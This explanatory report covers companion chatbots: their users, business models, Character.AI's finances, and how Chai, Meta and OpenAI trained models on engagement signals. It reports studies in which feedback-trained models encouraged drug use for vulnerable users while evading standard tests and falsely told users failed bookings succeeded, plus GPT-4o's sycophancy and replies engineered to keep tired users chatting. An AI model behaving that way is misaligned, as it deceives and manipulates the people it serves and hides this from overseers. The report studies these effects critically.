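# Engagement-driven design in companion chatbots and the shift to role-play and creation platforms

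## What is a companion chatbot, and how does it differ from a role-play or creation platform?

A companion chatbot is an AI character that a company designs, or a person adopts, for a continuing personal relationship rather than for a task. Users talk to it by text or voice, and it may act as a friend, mentor, relative or romantic partner, the roles that *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) lists in its definition. Replika, an app in which each user has one such character, is among the best known. On role-play and creation platforms such as Character.AI, users write and publish their own characters and talk to those written by others. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025.

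Most of these products are built around open-ended chat, meaning free-text conversation with an AI character, without a set plot, menu of choices or ending. On a creation platform, users mainly make and share stories, videos or characters, and private conversation with a character is secondary or absent. The distinction became important in practice in November 2025, when Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from users under 18 and left them with tools for making things such as videos.

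### How developers assemble a character

Every character runs on a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, one fragment at a time. The app supplies the character's name, its history and any record of the user as text, because the model has none of these on its own. When the user sends a message, the app assembles a document containing a description of the character, some saved facts about the user, as much of the recent conversation as will fit, and finally the new message. The model continues the document with the character's reply. The app displays the reply, adds it to the conversation, and rebuilds the whole document for the next message.

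A character's persona is its written description. On Character.AI, a creator writes this description from the character's point of view, adds a greeting, and can supply sample conversations that show how the character should sound. Creating a character takes little more than this, which is how one service can host vast numbers of them. The characters can share a model and differ only in the text the app gives it.

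Memory requires extra software, because a model can take in only so much text at once and the oldest messages eventually have to be dropped. Many apps therefore save short notes during the conversation (the user has a sister, the exam is on Thursday) and add the relevant ones to the model's input weeks later. A voice is usually speech software reading the reply aloud, and an avatar is a picture or animated figure shown beside it. Users can adjust many of these features. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) lists a choice of models, memory settings, switching between text, images and voice, and role-play functions for personalising the storyline.

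Some characters now also run while the user is away. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four task assistants. Both groups used a memory store, a timer that runs the model at intervals (developers call it a heartbeat), and a routine for messaging the user unprompted. The assistants used the timer and memory to keep a task going, while the companions more often used these parts to produce a diary entry about the character's own day, a record of the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, or a message sent only for the sake of the relationship.

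Feng and colleagues did not run the systems, and they left out closed-source commercial products, so Replika or Character.AI may work differently. Still, the comparison suggests that a companion differs from an assistant in its persona and settings, not in its underlying machinery.

### Kinds of product

Replika is the standard example of a chatbot built around a single lasting companion. A new user fills in a long questionnaire about what they want and about their mental health, designs one character, and keeps it. The character appears as an animated figure in a room the user can decorate. It also has a "diary", which Rauh and colleagues note adds to the illusion that it stays active while the app is closed. Nomi starts in much the same way, though subscribers can add more characters.

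A character platform is more like a video site, with a large catalogue of characters, many made by other users. A person may try several in an evening. Examples include Character.AI, Chai, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Talkie's Chinese sister app, Xingye. Much of the conversation is role-play, in which the user and the AI each speak as a character in an invented situation. They might play a detective and a suspect, or two rivals at a school for wizards.

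In a text game, the model acts as the narrator. AI Dungeon, an early example from 2019, describes a scene, the player types what their hero does, and the narration continues from there. A structured story gives the user less freedom, since they steer mainly by choosing among options, while AI Dungeon lets them type anything. A player can therefore chat with an innkeeper instead of fighting the dragon, and at that point the game has become open-ended chat in a fantasy setting.

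People also turn general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into companions, though their makers offer them mainly for other purposes. Users do this by prompting the assistant to take on a personality and a social role, as *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) describes. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had gone further and added features such as memory files and scheduled wake-ups. Nine described the result as a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience before they started. Some people form a relationship with an assistant unintentionally while using it for work, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research for governments.

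How often people use general-purpose chatbots as companions varies by source. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community about AI relationships, found that ChatGPT was the companion system in 36.7% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. These figures come from one self-selected forum and don't indicate market share, but *Large Language Lovers* (2026) also reports that general-purpose chatbots are becoming more popular for companionship.

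Researchers have trouble separating these kinds of app. Rauh and colleagues planned to study apps with a single companion, but widened their scope because most self-described companion apps let users have several characters. The five apps they chose range from Replika to Linky, which has daily tasks, slot-machine games and an extensive character marketplace. *Large Language Lovers* groups Replika with Character.AI as a role-play platform, nearly the opposite of how Rauh and colleagues classify it.

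### One character, three uses

An example shows why the labels are hard to apply consistently. Suppose a user writes a character named Ingrid, who keeps an inn on a mountain pass. The user types, "I made it over the pass. Is there any soup left?" and Ingrid answers, "There's always soup for you. Sit down and tell me what happened out there."

The same persona, model and opening lines can lead to three different kinds of exchange, and one person could go through all of them in a single sitting. If the user replies that wolves took the second horse, the exchange is an adventure story and Ingrid is a character in it. If the user says that the bus was late and work was dull, and they chat for ten minutes as they did the previous two nights, Ingrid is company and the inn is only a setting. If the user writes, "I haven't told anyone this, but I can't face school tomorrow," Ingrid has become a confidant,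 and the fictional innkeeper's next line may matter quite a lot.

Users describe a similar range of roles for their chatbots. The twenty people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) used Replika, Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude and others. Between them, they used these chatbots as romantic partners, friends, sources of emotional support, creative collaborators and role-playing partners. In the Reddit community, *My Boyfriend is AI* classed 7.5% as consciously role-playing and 42.2% as treating the companion as fairly humanlike, with a strong suspension of disbelief.

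The definition should therefore cover how people use a chatbot as well as how it was designed. Bengio and colleagues define AI companions as chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users", which excludes an assistant that somebody has turned into a boyfriend. Including use makes companions difficult to count, because a product's label doesn't show how many people use it as one.

### How many people use them

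Companies measure engagement by how much people use a product, such as the minutes they spend, the messages they send, or the days on which they return. Retention is the share of users who are still active a given time after first using the product. If 100 people install an app on the same day and 20 are still using it a month later, its one-month retention is 20%, and the other 80 have churned. A headline user total is a poor measure of either engagement or retention. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) repeats Replika's figure of more than 30 million registered users by August 2024, which includes people who tried the app once and left. Bengio and colleagues report that some companion apps have tens of millions of *active* users.

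Surveys can ask people directly about their use instead of relying on product labels, but the results depend on the question. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives the broadest recent figures for American children, from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, as had 73% of 13-year-olds, and 47% of teenagers used AI at least weekly. These figures combine occasional questions to ChatGPT with nightly conversations on Character.AI, so they give only an upper limit on companion use.

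In surveys that ask narrower questions, about a third of young people report using AI for companionship or other social purposes. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion, while 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. A 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, cited by Rauh and colleagues, found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users, but only 33% used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance. Because the surveys differed in ages, countries and wording, the matching 33% figures are probably partly a coincidence.

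*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". This broad category covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Rainie and Husser (2026), who direct the center and the university's poll, put detailed questions to 1,000 of these users in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Two-thirds had used AI to entertain themselves and 38% for advice on personal matters, but only 20% had used it when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. This means about 5% of online adults turn to a chatbot when lonely and a little over 2% use one for romance. Few of the users surveyed had built anything like a character; 19% had given the chatbot a name and 16% had customised its personality. In the same six months,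 83% had used ChatGPT for some purpose and 8% had used Character.AI.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The share of companion use could be somewhat higher, because sorting by topic would miss a user who tells a named persona about dinner every night. The figure is also a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many people use ChatGPT this way.

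### Why people say they use them

Much of what is commonly said about why people use companion chatbots comes from a survey by Liu and colleagues of 404 adults who had used them weekly for at least a month. Bengio and colleagues reproduce it in a chart that shows fun and curiosity as the top reasons for continuing, ahead of passing time, reducing stress and seeking companionship. In the original survey, curiosity about the technology made up 31% of the reasons for starting and 21% of the reasons for continuing. Entertainment made up 26% and 24%, and companionship 12% and 10%. One participant used chatbots to rehearse dialogue for a Dungeons & Dragons game. Another, who sometimes felt lonely, liked talking to something that would not judge.

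The original chart labels these percentages as shares of all responses, so if participants chose more than one reason, more than 12% of them wanted companionship. The participants came from an online survey panel, and all were at least 18. Some used their chatbot for recipe ideas, so this is a fairly broad notion of a companion.

Forums give a very different impression. *Frictionless Love* (2026) sorted 8,207 Reddit interactions by the role the companion played, and friend (36%) and romantic partner (31%) were by far the most common. People who post about their companion presumably care about it more than the average user does, so the shares for regular users probably fall between the forum and panel figures.

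There is less evidence about why children use chatbots. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that most say they use them for help with homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. Fun seems a weak explanation for teenagers' use of AI in general, since only 11% of teenage users in the Common Sense Media survey said they enjoyed it "a lot".

The same people also report different motives depending on how a question is worded. In the Elon survey, 20% picked loneliness as an occasion for using AI, but 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with it just to feel less alone. Based on the second question, about 10% of online American adults use AI for company, roughly double the estimate based on the first.

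## Why do companies want users to talk longer and grow attached?

Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). How much a company gains from a longer conversation depends on how it charges, and some companies lose money on every extra minute.

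### How the apps make money

In a draft listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange, MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie and Xingye, describes the usual sources of revenue. Subscribers pay upfront for premium features and cannot get a refund. Users can also buy credits to spend on virtual items. Advertisers pay mainly when somebody views or clicks on an ad.

A subscription costs the same whether the subscriber chats for five minutes a day or five hours, so the company needs the subscriber to renew. Advertising income rises with time in the app, because longer sessions have room for more advertisements. In-app purchases depend on how much a user wants something at a particular moment, and a person who is fond of a character presumably wants more things for it. MiniMax even has to estimate how long its paying users stay, because its accounts spread the income from lasting virtual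 items over that period.

Startups can also live for years on money from investors, who look at engagement. Long conversations helped Character.AI raise money well before they brought in much revenue. In *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), the venture capital firm a16z wrote that users spent "a whopping two hours per day" on the platform. It also described a "data flywheel", the idea that conversations supply data for improving a product, which then attracts more conversations. The funding round that a16z led valued the company at $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). In January 2024, subscriptions were still bringing in only about $0.6 million a month, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

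### What lower churn is worth

Suppose that 20% of an app's subscribers cancel each month. Of 100 people who sign up, 80 are still paying in the second month, 64 in the third, and so on. All those months add up to 500, an average of 5 per person. In general, the expected stay is 1 divided by the monthly churn. Multiplying this by the monthly margin, which is what a subscriber pays in a month minus what it costs to serve them, gives the subscriber's lifetime value:

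lifetime value = monthly margin ÷ monthly churn

If a $10 monthly subscription costs the company $4 in computing and payment fees, the margin is $6 a month. At 20% monthly churn, a subscriber stays 5 months on average and has a lifetime value of $30. Cutting churn to 15% raises the expected stay to 6.7 months and the lifetime value to $40, a third more at the same price. If the company spends $35 on advertising to find each new subscriber, this turns a $5 loss per subscriber into a $5 gain.

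The formula assumes constant churn, but churn is rarely constant because new users tend to leave faster than long-term ones. It also treats money next year as equal to money today. It still shows why a company would work hard to cut churn by a few percentage points.

Chowdhry (2025), in *CHAI*, reports that Chai avoided broad advertising and spent its money acquiring highly engaged users with a high lifetime value. The company expected to earn back the cost of acquiring a customer in under a year.

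### Why attachment makes people stay

Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up their emails has good reason to switch to a cheaper one that works equally well. A companion chatbot is harder to replace because the user has spent months telling it about their life and would have to start again with a new one. Economists call the money, effort or loss involved in moving to a competitor a switching cost.

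Only part of a companion can be moved to another app. The creator of Ingrid the innkeeper could paste her description into a new app in a minute, but the saved notes about the user may stay behind, and a different model would produce different replies from the same description. The new Ingrid might be chattier, or forget the lost horse. This hardly matters to someone who only wants an adventure story, but someone who has talked to her every night since March may not see her as the same character.

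Attachment reduces churn by making the product more valuable to the user and rival products worse substitutes. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because companies seldom publish churn rates, let alone separate ones for attached and casual users.

Attachment and long conversations also don't always go together. For a company that charges a flat fee, a nearly ideal subscriber spends five minutes every evening saying goodnight to a character and would be miserable without it. Someone who chats for six hours a day and cancels after a month may cost the company more than they paid.

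### Each reply costs money

A chatbot company has to run a language model for every reply, so its costs rise with use, whereas a video platform spends very little to show an existing video to one more person.

Under a flat subscription, extra minutes bring in no direct revenue and add to computing costs, but they can still be worth paying for if they keep people subscribed. In the example above, the company could spend up to $1.50 more a month on each subscriber to cut churn from 20% to 15%. The margin would fall from $6 to $4.50, but the lifetime value would still be $30. If the company spent more than that for the same reduction in churn, the lifetime value would fall below $30.

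When a chatbot carries advertising, longer conversations bring in more money. They add to profit only if the advertisements shown during the extra minutes earn more than the replies cost to generate.

### Character.AI's figures

Character.AI's finances are known in unusual detail because it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and its chief executive, Colin Adams, had to describe them in a sworn declaration. Rijo reports that Adams said the platform had about 12 million monthly users, and that active users spent about 120 minutes a day on it on average. Revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. Computing cost $56.1 million from January to August, according to PYMNTS, or about $7 million a month.

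This works out at roughly 44 cents of revenue and 58 cents of computing per monthly user. If all 12 million people really spent two hours a day on the platform, Character.AI was earning less than one cent per hour of conversation. (The average probably covers only people who opened the app on a given day, in which case the hourly figure would be higher.)

The user figures are uncertain. Adams's declaration does not date them, and Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025, so the figures could describe the platform before or after it lost much of its teenage use. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* gives earlier figures of 20 million monthly users and 80 minutes a day, citing the previous chief executive, Karandeep Anand. That put Character.AI ahead of Instagram, at 70 minutes, and just behind YouTube, at 84. The average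 may have risen to 120 minutes because lighter users left. The company may instead have measured it differently or reused an old number, since a company looking for a buyer has some reason to choose a higher figure.

Character.AI spent about $1.32 on computing for every dollar of revenue, a ratio that doesn't depend on the number of users. That figure compares its best month of revenue with an eight-month average of computing costs, so the gap over the whole period was, if anything, wider.

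Even with advertising, an extra hour from a typical free user probably lost money. Advertising revenue in August covered only about 36% of an average month's computing bill, so it would have covered the free users only if they accounted for no more than about 36% of the computing. That seems unlikely, since Rijo cites a count of only about 139,000 paying subscribers in December 2024, on a platform with millions of users.

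Subscribers look much more profitable. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, a piece of investor research, puts the load at over a billion queries a day. At that volume, $7 million a month works out to about a fortieth of a cent per query. If a query is roughly one reply, a subscriber who receives 200 replies a day costs about $1.40 a month to serve. Subscribers may get longer memories or larger models than the average user, but even at several times the cost, many would remain profitable. The company struggled because so many of its users paid nothing.

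Character.AI's computing costs fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays Koebler's reporting. Adams attributed savings to cheaper chips and to the company adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. Monthly advertising revenue grew fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026. Given these trends, a manager could reasonably have expected free users' time to become profitable eventually, and wanted to keep those users until then.

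Monthly revenue per user also rose, from about 13 cents to 44 cents in August 2026. The earlier figure is calculated from the annual revenue of just over $30 million and more than 20 million monthly users that Anand had described, according to 刘 (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anand admitted that making money had not been a priority before 2025, when the company sped up its push into subscriptions and advertising. It added in-app purchases in early 2026, but subscriptions and advertising already account for the full $5.3 million, so the purchases either earned very little or are counted under one of those two categories.

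The company was still losing $8–9 million a month in August. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Legal costs contributed, but computing plus salaries and benefits, which were about $2.5 million a month, exceeded revenue by more than $4 million. Koebler reports that the company described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

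### Other companies

MiniMax's costs have fallen even further relative to revenue. In 2023, its cost of sales was 124.7% of revenue, and more than 90% of that cost was for running its models. In the first nine months of 2025, the cost of sales was 76.7% of revenue, so the company earned more from its products than it spent delivering them. It reported 27.6 million average monthly users and about 1.77 million paying users over those nine months.

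These figures cover the whole company, including its video generator and its sales to other businesses, so Talkie's own results might be better or worse. They also exclude the cost of training models, some of which Adams's computing figure for Character.AI may include. MiniMax's cloud bill for training was more than two and a half times its revenue over the same nine months. It is fair to conclude that chat and media products can cover their running costs, although Character.AI's did not.

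Chai seems to have found a better balance, at least in revenue. Chai (2026) reports that its annual recurring revenue (subscription-style income at the current yearly rate) grew from $20 million at the start of 2025 to $58 million at the end. In a July 2026 press release, the company claimed over $100 million a year with a staff of around 15. These figures are the private company's own and don't include costs. Sacra attributes part of Chai's success to its use of smaller models, which are cheaper to run.

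Since then, Chai has chosen to spend more on each user. In 2025 it said it would use newly raised investment to double the computing per user. In December 2025 it introduced much larger models, after which screen time and revenue both rose by 25%, according to the timeline on Chai's website. The company was already growing quickly, so the new models may not account for all of the increase. But Chai is making the same trade-off as in the subscription example, accepting a higher cost per reply in return for users who stay longer and pay more.

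Replika relies more on subscriptions. Sacra describes it as much smaller than Character.AI but with higher revenue per user. This fits a product built around one lasting character, where the company can do well with a modest number of long-term users, even if none of them spends an exceptional amount of time chatting.

### Is engagement really the goal?

Keeping users in the app longer is one of Chai's stated goals. In the timeline on its website, the company says it began training larger models in November 2025 "with the goal of increasing user revenue and screentime". It also describes tuning an earlier model so that chat sessions were less likely to end.

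Character.AI fits this pattern less well. It moved to cheaper models to save money, and Koebler calls the result "enshittifying", slang for making a product worse to get more money out of it. A company that valued time spent above all else would not have made that switch. Companies seem to pursue engagement as a means to income and cut back on it when it stops being profitable.

Companies can reasonably reply that people talk to these characters for a long time because they enjoy it. A good novel also holds people's attention, and few people object to that. Fun and curiosity were the main draws in the survey by Liu and colleagues, and people who renew a subscription are usually getting something for their money. Companies can also track better signs of satisfaction than time. Chai, for example, has trained its models to reduce how often users ask for a different reply.

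Time spent and revenue look the same whether a user enjoyed a two-hour role-play session or had meant to stop after twenty minutes. To tell the two apart, a company would have to ask users afterwards whether they were glad they stayed, or check whether they had tried to cut down.

Averages also leave out everyone who quit. Rijo notes that court filings put Character.AI's current and past users at about 163 million, so its 12 million monthly users are around 7% of the total. MiniMax's 27.6 million monthly users are about 13% of the 212 million individuals it says it has served across all its products. These percentages are not monthly churn rates, and the totals must include many people who tried a service once and perhaps some who opened several accounts. Chai also says that many AI startups struggled with churn, but it does so in a press release about its own success, which is not a neutral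 source on its rivals.

If most people leave, the apps can't be irresistible to everybody. High churn also makes the long hours of the remaining users poor evidence that users in general are satisfied, since the dissatisfied ones have mostly gone.

A small group of subscribers who stay a long time can matter a great deal to the business. If 90 of 100 new subscribers cancel at a rate of 50% a month and the other 10 at a rate of 5%, the 90 stay for 2 months on average and pay for 180 months in total, while the 10 stay for 20 months on average and pay for 200. Halving the cancellation rate of the 90 would add 180 paid months, while halving that of the 10 would add 200.

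A company with high churn can have good reason to focus on the few users who are most attached, as Chai did in its marketing. Some of these users will be contented hobbyists with a long-running story. Others may want to leave but find it difficult, and the company earns just as much from their subscriptions.

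## How is a chatbot trained to prolong conversation?

The best-documented example of training a companion chatbot to prolong conversation comes from Chai. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a method that made conversations on Chai's app about 50% longer. The researchers assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. If so, a company can train a chatbot from records of users' behavior, without asking for their opinions.

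### Chai's method

The team fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-J, a freely available language model, on novels and other literature because standard collections of dialogue had made its replies bland.

Next they needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Human raters are slow and expensive, so the team labelled replies automatically, with a 1 for engaging and a 0 for unengaging. They tried several labels:

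- Whether the user kept talking. A reply gets a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, the last two replies in every conversation get a 0.
- Whether the user asked for a new reply. The app has a button for this, and any reply that the user regenerated gets a 0.
- Whether the user gave a high rating. The app asks for one to four stars on about 5% of replies, and a reply gets a 1 if it reaches a chosen number of stars.

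They used the labels to train a reward model, a second and much smaller model that scores replies. Given the recent conversation and a possible reply, it estimates the probability that the reply deserves a 1:

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, conversation so far)

Here r is the reply and y is its label.

The reward model doesn't alter the chatbot. When a user sends a message, the system draws N different replies from the chatbot, which vary because a language model picks its words partly at random. It then scores them all and sends the best one, a procedure called best-of-N selection:

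reply sent = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N}

"Argmax" means the reply for which R is largest. Chai mostly used N = 4.

### Four replies to a tired user

Suppose someone has been chatting with Ingrid, the innkeeper from the earlier example, and types, "It's past one, I should go to sleep." The system generates four possible replies. The scores in this table are invented.

| Candidate reply | Chance that the user keeps talking | Chance that the user doesn't ask for a new reply |
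|---|---|---|
| "Goodnight. Sleep well." | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| "Goodnight. I'll keep some soup warm for tomorrow." | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| "Already? The inn gets so lonely at night." | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| "Sleep, then. I'll tell you tomorrow who came asking for you." | 0.70 | 0.95 |

If the reward model predicts whether the user keeps talking, the system sends the last of these four replies. This best-of-four selection raises the chance that the user keeps talking to 70%, from an average of 40% if the reply were picked at random.

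A reward model that predicts retries would favour the soup reply, since users rarely regenerate a pleasant goodnight. Chai also tried a label that required the user both to keep talking and not to ask for a new reply. If the two events are independent, their probabilities multiply to about 0.20 for the soup reply and 0.67 for the mysterious visitor, so the visitor still scores higher.

Plain goodnights score badly because they come at the end of conversations in the training data. A user says goodnight, the chatbot says it back, and the user puts the phone down. The chatbot's goodnight gets a 0 because it is the last reply, even if the user was happy with it.

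Selection can also make a rare kind of reply common. Say the chatbot answers 5% of goodnights with a cliffhanger, and cliffhangers always get the top score. With four candidates, the chance that at least one is a cliffhanger is 1 − 0.95⁴, so the user sees one about 19% of the time. With sixteen candidates, the chance is 56%.

Irvine and colleagues don't report which kinds of reply their reward model favoured, so it's unclear how often Chai's characters did anything like this.

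### What Chai measured

The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. Chai then ran live A/B tests, randomly assigning some users to the system with a reward model and others to the same chatbot without one. Most tests tracked users for twelve hours or a little longer. The main measure was mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of user messages per session:

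MCL = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_S) ÷ S

S is the number of sessions, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of user messages in each. Three sessions with 4, 6 and 20 user messages have an MCL of 10.

A reward model trained on 24 million replies raised mean conversation length (MCL) by about 50%. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points, though part of the rise came from showing the reward model more of the conversation. Drawing sixteen candidate replies instead of four raised MCL by a further 13.6%. Chai stuck with four because extra candidates cost money and slow down the reply, and one added second of delay cut MCL by 3%.

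The abstract gives a larger gain of "up to 70%", which no single experiment in the paper reaches. The figure may combine two results, since a 51% gain from the reward model followed by 13.6% from the extra candidates would come to about 71%. The paper is also visibly unfinished, with an "X" in place of some numbers.

For retention, Chai assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for thirty days. One such test compared three reward models with having none:

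| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would otherwise still have been active on day 30, a 30% improvement means 13.

The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the bottom two rows are hard to tell apart, but both look better than the top one. A company that depends on subscriptions would therefore benefit more from avoiding annoying replies than from lengthening each session. Combining the two approaches, as Chai did, would work at least as well.

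The conversation-length results also leave out the longest conversations. A few conversations on Chai ran to thousands of messages, which made the average unstable, so the team counted only those of 100 messages or fewer. A conversation that a reward model stretched from 90 messages to 110 would therefore drop out of the average. The method's effect on people who chat for hours could be larger or smaller than 50%.

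Irvine and colleagues did not measure effects on well-being, such as whether users slept less, felt lonelier or were glad they had stayed. Their closest measure was the star ratings. Reward models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars raised MCL by 8.7% and 9.8%, while one trained to predict the full four stars raised it by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The team took this to mean that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking out top-rated ones. Because each rating covers a single reply, a user can rate every reply highly and still regret staying up to chat.

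### How manipulation can arise without anyone intending it

Chai's formula gives a higher score to any wording that makes another message more likely, so it can reward flattery, suspense and guilt without mentioning them. People tend to answer praise with thanks and a half-told secret with a question, and many would feel rude leaving a sad character without comforting it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tests whether curiosity, guilt or anger explains why users stay after a manipulative farewell. The fine-tuning on novels may add to the problem, since novelists are good at ending chapters in ways that keep people reading.

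Much of Chai's improvement may still have come from better replies. GPT-J was a weak model by later standards, and all three reward models in the thirty-day test cut the retry rate by about 8%, even the one trained only on whether users kept talking. This suggests that the system was filtering out many dull or incoherent replies. Newer models produce fewer of those, so a company that keeps optimising for the same target after fixing them may find that more of the remaining gain comes from making it harder for users to leave.

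Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this kind of pressure in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations with users simulated by another language model. In each round, the simulated users approved or disapproved of the model's replies, and the training made approved replies more likely.

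Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style conversations, some simulated users wanted encouragement for things like drug use, and the model learned to give it. In a booking task, the model learned to report that the booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the failure.

In one version of the therapy task, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the trained models often scored no worse than before.

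Williams and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data did little to fix the problem, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of booking instead.

The main weakness of the experiment is that its designers decided how the susceptible users would respond, so it can't show how many real people reward a chatbot for harmful advice. It does show that if such people exist and the chatbot can recognise them from context, ordinary training on feedback can be enough to make the chatbot single them out. The chatbot was trained to look only one or two messages ahead, so the result didn't depend on a long-term plan to win a user's trust.

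### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

ChatGPT users encountered a milder version of this problem in April 2025, after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, on April 24 and 25. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

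OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

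Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that the update, known internally as HH, did well in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Before its release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off and was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released HH based on the A/B results.

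Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the updates that were too sycophantic. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, The Wall Street Journal traces GPT-4o's popularity to millions of daily comparisons in which users picked the better of two replies. It reports that engineers kept relying on such signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

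OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits may be a safer target, but daily returns were one of the measures on which HH had looked so good. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

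### Meta's experiments

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training on the behaviour of real users. In the earlier one, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would receive a heart emoji. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They then trained versions of the assistant to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, varying the weight given to hearts.

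The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts in a live test, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became bubblier, and it began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every message. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one.

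This is almost the reverse of the Chai example. A friendly goodnight gets a 0 if the label is whether the user kept talking, but has a good chance of getting a heart if the label is affection. The side effects of training on user behaviour depend heavily on which behaviour the company picks, and they can reduce engagement as well as increase it.

Meta's later paper on companion-style products, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its stated goal is to improve engagement breadth, the average share of days on which a person uses the product, and engagement depth, the amount of use among people who use it at all. The paper doesn't give a unit for depth. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch did better than their predecessors in week-long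 A/B tests. The biggest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Meta's process has the same basic parts as Chai's, but it changes the chatbot itself. Meta samples real conversations, generates several replies to each, scores them and trains the next model on the highest-scoring ones. It then applies reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the model towards higher-scoring replies. The main score comes from paid annotators, who compare replies by how engaging they are. Meta also built a model to predict whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, which is close to Chai's label with K = 1.

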